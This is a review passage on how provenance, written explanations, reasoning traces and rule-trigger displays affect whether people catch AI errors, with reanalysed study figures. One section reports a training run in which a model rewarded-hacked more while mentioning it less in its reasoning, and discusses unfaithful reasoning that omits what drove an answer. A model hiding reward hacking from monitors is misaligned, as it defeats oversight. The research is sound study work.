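The documents carried no names, and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge reliability for themselves and gave more credit to passages with statistics. Statistics in a passage can therefore make it seem more credible, much as links accompanying it can.

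In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of evidence. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had apparently extracted from conservation articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The acceptance and rejection rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

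| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| Explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% | 81% |

People who saw paragraphs instead of the full article spent about 13 seconds less per answer and caught at least as many errors. The explanation saved more time, but people who saw it missed most of the errors. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

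The figures imply a *d′* between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, so the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers, with *c* at about −0.4 for the full article, −0.1 for the paragraphs and −1.2 for the explanation. The paragraphs made people stricter, which helped them catch errors but also led them to reject more right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. If so, people treated missing evidence as evidence against the answer, even though three paragraphs can't show what the rest of the article contains.

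This problem should be worse for answers that draw on a whole article, such as a list of every threat to a species. People were somewhat more accurate on lists and summaries when they had the full article than when they had the paragraphs, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location.

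Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence, so their results apply to people who look at it. They also didn't include a group without evidence, so their experiment is more useful for choosing between kinds of evidence than for deciding whether to show any.

The form of the evidence can affect how people judge a claim, even when the content is much the same. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* compared its step-by-step citations for a data analysis with the computer code. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they had the citations than when they had the code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow. There was no evidence of a difference for correct claims. This result fits the cost-benefit account, though participants rated claims rather than deciding whether to act on them.

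Evidence that is easy to see can also impress people who don't examine it. *VArify* (2026) presents a system for checking a language model's answers about food science. It cites research in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) sometimes over-trusted a language model's wrong outputs when a helpful-looking diagram came with them.

### Checking each claim in a research task

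Most of these tasks had short answers and evidence that took a minute or two to read. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested provenance on longer work. Their system, PaperTrail, splits a language model's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. It shows which of the answer's claims have support and, unlike ordinary citations, also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

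Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft summarised four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. While editing, the participants could question a chatbot about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler display for the other, which showed the matching passage from a paper when they clicked on a sentence. The study therefore compared detailed provenance with ordinary provenance and had no condition without provenance.

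| | Simpler display | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

With PaperTrail, usability and trust in the model fell significantly, but there was no significant difference in people's confidence or in their reliance on the model (how much of its text they kept).

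One possible reason is that they didn't have time to act on their doubts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. Over half the participants mentioned the time limit as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. In terms of the cost-benefit account, PaperTrail may have raised people's estimate of how often the model was wrong without making it easy enough to act on that estimate.

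The study may also have been too small to detect a change. With 26 people each compared with themselves, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was larger than about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers also excluded another 12 people who finished the study, for reasons such as rushing through without using the system, entering gibberish or giving up on the system because of delays. In a real office, people who give up on a slow display would still be using the AI's text.

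The measure of reliance is also a problem. The researchers counted how many words each person added, deleted or replaced, ignoring minor words, and scaled the result by the length of the longer text. Deleting "not" from a false sentence might correct it with a single edit, while rewriting a paragraph to improve its style would count as a large fall in reliance even if every error remained. Someone who checked the whole draft and found it sound would get the same score as someone who never read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edited texts were more accurate, so the study can't show whether people caught more errors.

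PaperTrail labelled claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the draft that people were editing. A researcher who found an unsupported claim in an answer still had to check whether the draft contained the same mistake. Labelling claims in the draft itself might have had more effect on the editing.

PaperTrail's labels could also be wrong. In tests of claim extraction, it recovered 62% of the reference claims in one collection and 88% in another. If a claim appears to lack support, the language model may have invented it, or PaperTrail may have missed the evidence. Users can't easily tell which, so they may have to check PaperTrail's labels too.

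### Making people look

Designers can try to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Software might ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, delay the suggestion, or prompt them to consider risks and alternatives. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing made people accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones.

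Such caution can do more harm than good. Suppose software makes 100 suggestions, of which 95 are right. A 30-second delay on each raises the share of wrong suggestions that people reject from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of right ones they accept from 95% to 90%. In this invented case, the delays add 50 minutes, and people reject one more wrong suggestion and about five more right ones. The delays might be worthwhile for drug doses, where an error can kill, but hardly for spelling corrections.

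Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives them something to compare with the suggestion and keeps them from adopting it before they have thought about the case. But people who have formed their own answer tend to stick to it, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found with calorie estimates. A nurse who has settled on 250 micrograms may then be slower to accept a correct suggestion of 125. The nurse also has to do the work that the software was supposed to save.

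Forcing people to pause doesn't give them anything to check. A nurse who waits 30 seconds without access to the guideline or the laboratory record knows no more than before. *VArify* similarly criticizes forcing for encouraging reflection without helping people locate the fault, and combines forcing with evidence that people can inspect and repair. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing could work better alongside explanations that are easy to verify, because people would get more from the extra effort.

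Gentler designs try to steer readers' attention. Kim and colleagues propose putting sources above the explanation, so that readers see the evidence before a persuasive paragraph, and having software highlight contradictions. Some designs go further and show the evidence without a verdict. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest giving simple links for easy questions and detailed claim-by-claim evidence for complex or controversial ones. This would save effort, but the software would have to identify risky questions, and it may be most confident about the errors that people need to catch.

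## Written reasons and displayed reasoning

A hospital guideline comes from outside the software, so a nurse can check a suggested dose against it. A written reason usually comes from the model that made the suggestion, or from a similar one. A written reason can still help readers catch a mistake if the reasons for wrong answers differ noticeably from the reasons for right ones, for example by containing a false step or a gap in the argument.

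### How a good argument can support a wrong answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, print an exam problem that shows how easily this could happen. The problem is to find the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. A standard trick based on symmetry reduces this to the integral of *x*² cos *x* from 0 to π/2, and integration by parts then gives

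π²/4 − 2*K*

where *K* is the integral of *x* sin *x* from 0 to π/2. *K* equals 1, so the answer is π²/4 − 2, which is option A. Anyone who slips on a sign and makes *K* equal to −1 gets π²/4 + 2, which is option B.

A model could therefore write a derivation of B that matches the derivation of A except for one wrong sign. A reader who can integrate by parts has a good chance of finding the error, but the two derivations look equally sound to anyone else.

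A reader can rule out B more quickly by bounding the integral. Between 0 and π/2, *x*² cos *x* is at most about 0.55, and the interval is about 1.57 long, so the integral must be less than 0.9, while option B is about 4.5. Neither derivation includes this check, so the reader has to think of it.

Language models will argue for a wrong answer if someone asks them to. Palod and colleagues produced some of the explanations in their experiment by giving a model each problem with a proposed answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. They suspect such explanations persuade people because developers train models to produce responses that users find satisfying. If so, a rater who misses the wrong sign would reward the derivation of B as much as the derivation of A.

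### Earlier experiments with explained predictions

Before language models could write good explanations, several studies reported that explaining an AI's suggestions improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. The explanations could have helped simply by persuading people to follow the AI.

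Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and kept about 100 per condition after screening. In two tasks, people decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. The third task used the law school admission questions from the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and the explanation was a written argument of up to two sentences.

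One of the researchers prepared these arguments, condensing explanations from a test preparation book for the right answers. The same researcher wrote arguments for the wrong answers, matching the tone and length of the others. Readers could therefore identify a bad argument only by its logic.

The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong on both the beer reviews and the law questions. But on the book reviews, where people could spot most of the AI's mistakes without help, explanations were associated with slightly better results when the AI was wrong.

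The confidence score was already a good clue to when the AI was wrong, so an explanation had to improve on it to be useful. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was less confident.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the AI's second choice alongside the case for its first. This did not significantly change accuracy, whether they showed the second case every time or only when the AI was unsure. When they showed it only when the AI was unsure, people agreed with the AI less often when it was more likely to be wrong, but the researchers point out that people who reject the AI's answer still have to find the right one.

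Other experiments give similar results on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's prediction and people who also saw an explanation or a confidence score. Accuracy was 0.07 standard deviations higher with the extra information, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). By contrast, people with explained AI advice did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI.

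An average effect near zero can hide the fact that some explanations help and others do harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The worst result in that sample came from Alufaisan and Marusich's *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). They found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but that explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

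*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a larger meta-analysis, found a small benefit from explaining AI advice. Across data from 7,706 people, explained advice led to accuracy 0.09 standard deviations higher than unexplained advice (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That would be about half a percentage point on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where people's scores had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 percentage points.

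Even this may overstate the effect. The effect was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05, which was not significant, in those with a low risk.

Explanations seem to affect trust more dependably than they affect accuracy. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), also a meta-analysis, found a significant positive correlation between explanations and trust, though it varied widely between studies. The rival account predicts roughly this pattern of more trust with almost no gain in accuracy.

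Explanations can help on some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people looking for defects in pictures of products did better with an AI that explained its verdicts, and were no slower. These explanations were not written arguments, and the inspectors could check the picture themselves.

Haag's meta-analysis covers explanations that show which facts influenced a prediction, give similar examples, or describe what would have changed the result. A paragraph from a language model could be more informative or more persuasive than these. Both meta-analyses of performance pooled accuracy, so they can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong predictions.

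### Reasons for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues tested explanations from language models and counted right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high school graduates who had studied some science but were unlikely to solve hard problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

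The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone
- one-sided reasons, up to 250 words on why the answer was correct
- two-sided reasons, up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be
- the reasoning trace, which is the full text that R1 generated before answering
- a reasoning summary, in which another model condensed the trace to less than 250 words

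According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

The first two columns below come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas given earlier. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a greater readiness to accept.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | *d′* | *c* |
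|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided reasons | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided reasons improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with the full trace as with two-sided reasons, and with every kind of explanation it was more than twice as large as with the bare answer. They also write that only two-sided reasons led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the bare answer did. The summary also did this, and so did the trace, by a fraction of a point.

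False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% for the four kinds of explanation. These figures contradict another of their conclusions, that traces and one-sided reasons increased false trust. They attribute the high figure for the bare answer to participants' limited knowledge. That may well be the cause, but it doesn't support the claim of an increase.

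The trace and two-sided reasons did differ in how readily people accepted answers. People who saw the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have judged 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with two-sided reasons. They would still have rejected more of the wrong answers with two-sided reasons (53%) than with the trace (46%).

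#### What 25 people per display can show

Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Participants made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones for each display. If these judgements were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two gaps would have a standard error of about 10 points.

Two-sided reasons widened the gap by about 15 points compared with the bare answer. If the reasons had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The same is true of the trace, and of the average for all four kinds of explanation. The researchers would have needed about 90 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point improvement.

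The firmest result is that people accepted about 14 percentage points more of the right answers when shown one-sided reasons or the trace than when shown only the answer. If the judgements are treated as independent, these differences just reach the 5% significance level. However, each person judged four right answers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Half of the judgements were also about the same four problems, so one unusual problem could have noticeably shifted the results.

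So the experiment gives some reason to hope that explanations help people who can't solve a problem themselves, but no basis for ranking the explanations. Its result for one-sided reasons resembles that of Kim and colleagues' larger experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that two-sided reasons help much. But their participants could often solve the tasks unaided and also saw the AI's confidence, so two-sided reasons had less to add.

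If two-sided reasons do help, it isn't clear why. They were twice as long as one-sided reasons, so people may have spent longer on the problem. The objections may also have been a general reminder that the answer could be wrong. An experimenter could test this by attaching objections from a different problem.

Readers may not learn much about the answer from the objections. For the integral, where R1 correctly chose option A, the reasons against it were that someone might misapply the symmetry trick or make *K* equal to −1. R1 had made neither mistake. A reader who can do the calculation could use these objections as a checklist, but other readers have no way to tell whether R1 actually made the mistakes.

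#### Whether helpful explanations went with right answers

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Combining the paper's figures shows how often they said yes for right answers and for wrong ones:

| Explanation | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided reasons | 84% | 82% |
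| Two-sided reasons | 76% | 69% |
| Reasoning summary | 66% | 62% |
| Full trace | 62% | 51% |

People found one-sided reasons helpful almost equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, so this impression didn't help them tell which it was. Their impression of the trace came closest to separating right answers from wrong ones, although the 11-point difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. A trace may contain false starts and doubts that a polished explanation leaves out.

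A summary can remove these clues. A wrong sign in the integration by parts would turn A into B, but the summary for the integral replaced that whole step with "After performing the necessary calculations", followed by the result.

People who saw traces seem to have read too much into them. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, of which only 55% were right. They accepted 36% of the other answers, of which 44% were right. Some people may have decided about the answer first and rated the trace to match, but either way, the acceptance rate differed much more between the two sets of answers than accuracy did.

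The effect of explanations also depended on what people knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 47% of bare answers correctly, 51% with one-sided reasons, and 57% to 59% with the other explanations. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with the bare answer (80%) and worst with two-sided reasons (62%). These subgroups are smaller still, so the exact order means little. But the result for one-sided reasons was near chance, as one would expect if readers can't find the wrong sign.

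### Whether displayed reasoning reports what drove the answer

Participants found one-sided reasons the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the trace the least helpful. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided reasons after seeing only the problem and the answer, so they could not have been an account of how R1 worked. They could only be plausible, while the trace had at least some chance of being faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the answer.

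Researchers can't easily observe the process inside a language model, so they look for behaviour that the displayed reasoning doesn't account for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several such behaviours. A model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether the Nile is longer than the Danube and whether the Danube is longer than the Nile, and justify it differently each time. It may also change its answer to fit a hint in the question, or write steps that contradict its final answer.

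Researchers can also tamper with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If they insert a mistake into one step and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

Studies using these methods have found that models such as R1, which reason at length before answering, are more faithful than other language models, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that the reasoning a model generates before answering may be more faithful than the text it then shows the user. If so, the explanations users see most often may reflect the model's actual process less accurately than the reasoning companies tend to withhold.

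A trace can also be accurate and still omit what mattered most. Suppose a model reads a note that the consultant prefers 125 micrograms of digoxin, proposes 125, and explains the proposal only by the patient's kidney function. Everything it says about the kidneys may be true. A nurse can check a false statement against the patient's record, but nothing in this explanation would prompt them to look for the note. *Lie to Me* cites research that treats this as a separate problem, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

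Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

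During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked hacking by how often it was mentioned in the reasoning would have thought it was declining.

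In a comparable run without this penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so it shows that training can teach a model to leave things out, but not how often released models do so. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained informative. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

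### Faithful accounts and helpful ones

A faithful account can be useless to the person reading it. If the hospital's software used another patient's laboratory result, a 3,000-word trace could show exactly how it calculated the dose. But a nurse with two minutes to spare would be unlikely to find the one number that matters, and would be better served by seeing just the result and the name of the patient it came from.

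Fok and Weld use their maze example to argue that an unfaithful account can be useful to someone who can check it. A written dose calculation supports the dose if the nurse can confirm the kidney result and follow the arithmetic, even if the model chose the dose by imitating similar orders.

A nurse who can't check the calculation may treat it as evidence that the model worked carefully, but it isn't evidence of that if the model never used it. Readers also seem poor at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw answers one at a time found them equally trustworthy whether the explanations were faithful or unfaithful.

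Faithfulness matters most when people want to predict what a model will do next. If the software keeps proposing the wrong dose for very old patients, a pharmacist investigating the error needs to know what influenced the proposals. A sound calculation that the model never used would mislead them. A faithful account can be as short as "This dose is based on similar orders and not on this patient's kidney result," which would tell the nurse what to check before giving the drug.

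## Showing which inputs or rules triggered a suggestion

A trigger display gives the nurse a fact about the patient instead of an argument about the dose. If it shows "Kidney test result above the limit", the nurse can check in the patient's record that the result exists, belongs to this patient and exceeds the limit, without knowing how the body gets rid of digoxin. A written reason may mention the same result, but it usually adds pharmacology that many readers can't check.

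When software follows explicit rules, its programmers can display the condition that triggered a suggestion, so the display is almost certain to show the real basis for it. But a language model's explanation may include a fact that had no influence on its answer. Disproving that fact would not disprove the real basis for the suggestion.

### True and false triggers

Suppose the hospital's software proposes halving the digoxin dose whenever a patient's creatinine is above 120. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level usually means the kidneys are working poorly. The screen shows "Creatinine 150, sample taken 06:40 today (limit 120)" and a proposed dose of 125 micrograms instead of 250. That dose would be wrong for each of the three invented patients below.

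One patient arrived on the ward at nine o'clock, so the kidney test sample taken at 06:40 must be someone else's. A nurse who was there when the patient arrived can see the mistake at once if the display includes the sample time. A display that said only "Kidney test result above the limit" would have left out the information needed to notice it.

Another patient is a bodybuilder with so much muscle that creatinine builds up even though the kidneys clear digoxin normally. The test result is accurate and above the rule's limit, but it doesn't mean that digoxin is clearing slowly. To catch this error, the nurse has to know why the rule uses creatinine. A written reason would be more useful here, because "This patient's kidneys are clearing digoxin slowly" is a false claim that the nurse can question.

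The last patient does have poor kidney function, so the trigger is true and relevant. But this patient also takes amiodarone, another heart drug, which raises the level of digoxin in the blood. The right dose is therefore 62.5 micrograms, but the rule ignores other drugs and suggests twice that. A nurse who confirms the creatinine result and understands why it matters may be reassured by that check and approve the suggested dose.

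Confirming a trigger should therefore raise the nurse's confidence only a little. Suppose 160 of 200 proposals are right, all with true triggers, and 10 of the 40 wrong ones have false triggers. Confirming the trigger then raises the chance that a proposal is right from 80% to 84% (160 of 190).

If nurses find a confirmed trigger too reassuring, showing triggers can do harm. Suppose they accept half of the 40 wrong proposals when they see no trigger, which makes 20 errors. Showing the trigger cuts acceptance of the 10 proposals with false triggers from 50% to 20%, which prevents three errors. If it also raises acceptance of the other 30 from 50% to 70%, it adds six errors, and the total rises to 23.

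More generally, let *a* be the share of wrong proposals that have false triggers, *d* the fall in acceptance of those proposals, and *u* the rise in acceptance of the other wrong ones. The display reduces the number of accepted errors only if

*a* × *d* > (1 − *a*) × *u*

Trigger displays should therefore work best where the rules are good but the data are unreliable. They should work worst where the data are reliable but the rules are crude, because people will keep confirming data that were already correct.

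### Rule traces in expert systems

Showing what triggered a suggestion is about as old as software that gives expert advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how the practice developed in MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections. Each question MYCIN asked the physician came from one of its rules. To help with debugging, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in programming code. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician.

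Randall Davis later replaced this command with two others, WHY and HOW. A physician could type WHY several times to follow the chain of reasoning from the current rule up to the program's overall goal, or use HOW to follow the other branches down.

The MYCIN team credits a 1973 essay by Gorry with much of its interest in explanation. Gorry argued that a program must show experts which facts and steps it used so that they can correct any that are wrong. The modern argument for showing which inputs or rules triggered a suggestion is similar.

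However, the team gave a broader list of reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Of these, debugging comes closest to catching wrong advice, and the team mostly discusses it as a job for the people who build the system. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, begins with the claim that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The team surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advisory system. This is evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but not that they would have used them to reject bad advice.

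MYCIN's rules also lacked the knowledge that would have helped with the bodybuilder. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program answered WHY by showing which rule needed a piece of information and what that rule would conclude, but it could not justify the rule itself. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give an example in which a rule guides the choice of carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The two drugs reinforce each other against serious infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but the rule doesn't mention this. An expert would already know it, but a novice could check the facts that the rule used and still not understand why the patient needed both drugs.

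Later researchers compared rule traces with other explanations. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps behind a conclusion, a justification for those steps, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, similarly concluded that acceptance may depend on justifications. It also found that requiring even a single keystroke to open an explanation may affect whether people read it.

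Neither result shows that justifications are better at helping people catch errors. Ye and Johnson studied changes in belief, and they expect their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where people can't easily check whether a decision is correct. There, a convincing justification for a wrong conclusion would also look like a success. A bare trace might persuade fewer people because it leaves them more to question, which could be an advantage.

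People may also want to know why software did nothing. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people a system's behavior with different kinds of explanation and tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had acted led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to less understanding than explanations of why it had acted.

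Their test measured whether people understood the system, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. But "why not" explanations could help when the system fails to make a suggestion, which leaves no trigger to check. For example, if the laboratory files one patient's high creatinine under another patient's name, the software won't suggest the lower dose that the first patient needs. A line such as "No change proposed: last creatinine 85, taken three weeks ago" would at least show the nurse that the result is old.

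### Explanations that predict a person's own opinion

Researchers can also test a trigger display in recommendation software by comparing what an explanation led people to expect of an item with what they later thought of it. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) asked people to rate books using only the explanation for the recommendation, and then to rate the same books again once they knew more about them. The two ratings should be close if the explanation was useful, while a purely persuasive explanation should make the first rating too high.

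"Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion" (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) compared three ways of explaining a book recommendation. One showed how readers with similar tastes had rated the book, another showed keywords from the book that matched the person's interests, and a third listed the person's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The ratings of similar readers led people to overestimate how much they would like the book. The other two explanations led to more accurate estimates.

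The list of influential past ratings shows what triggered a recommendation, and the person who gave those ratings is well placed to judge them. A shopper who sees that a dinosaur book was recommended because of a present they bought for a nephew can dismiss the recommendation at once. Few triggers are this easy to judge. The nurse, for example, knows less about the patient's kidneys than readers know about their own taste.

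In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people recommendations for popular films. Some explanations listed only a film's attractive features, while others also listed its drawbacks. People rated the purely positive explanations higher, although a list of drawbacks could help them avoid a film they would dislike. The study measured how effective the explanations seemed, not whether people correctly predicted their own enjoyment. A company that chose its explanations by such ratings might therefore leave out the drawbacks of what it recommends.

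### Learning why an aid might err

Software can also explain in general terms why it makes mistakes. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing this increased both their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

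This result conflicts with the expectation that telling people why an aid makes errors will make them more careful. The information could help them judge when to rely on the aid. For example, if they know that a detector mistakes the shadows of trees for soldiers, they can check for shadows when it reports a soldier and trust it more on open ground. But they might also treat the explanation as an excuse and see the aid as more competent overall, because an error that seemed baffling now has an ordinary cause.

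Greater reliance isn't always a mistake, because people often underuse good aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. According to its full title, operators use such aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. If someone has rejected a good aid after one strange mistake, learning what caused the mistake may help correct that. To tell whether knowing the cause improves calibration, an experimenter would have to check whether people rely on the aid less when that cause is present and more when it is absent.

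### Separate verdicts on used cars

A more recent experiment tested the effect of showing people the intermediate verdicts behind an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 real advertisements, with photographs and specifications such as mileage, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers without seeing the AI's advice.

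The researchers asked the model about each car three times, once with only the photographs and price, once with only the specifications and price, and once with everything. The answer based on everything became the AI's overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. The experiment therefore tested verdicts based on part of the information, rather than the inputs that triggered the overall verdict. A buyer can check a fact such as "Mileage 180,000 kilometres", but "Reasonable, judging by the photographs" is another opinion from the same AI.

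The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. They report the accuracy figures below, and the other columns come from applying the earlier formulas to their results.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| Overall, photo and specification verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 0.23 | −0.47 |
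| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| All three verdicts, each with explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Accuracy rose by about five percentage points from the barest display to the fullest. People followed more of the right advice but overrode less of the wrong advice. For every extra percentage point of right advice they followed, they overrode 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. That figure would have been 1 if they had simply agreed more with everything. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by *d′*, stayed low with every display. Each *d′* value has a standard error of about 0.1, even if every decision is treated as independent, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

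The gain in accuracy depended on how often the AI was right. If the acceptance rates had stayed the same but the AI had been right only half the time, the fullest display would have raised accuracy by about half a point instead of five. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the display would have made people less accurate.

Following more of this AI's advice was sensible, though. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups was. People overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

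The evidence that people followed right advice more often is stronger than the evidence that they overrode wrong advice less often. The four groups differed clearly in how often they followed right advice (*p* = 0.0008), but not in how often they overrode wrong advice (*p* = 0.218). People overrode wrong advice less often with the fullest display than with the barest, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 16. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so this is another experiment with few cases that test whether people catch errors.

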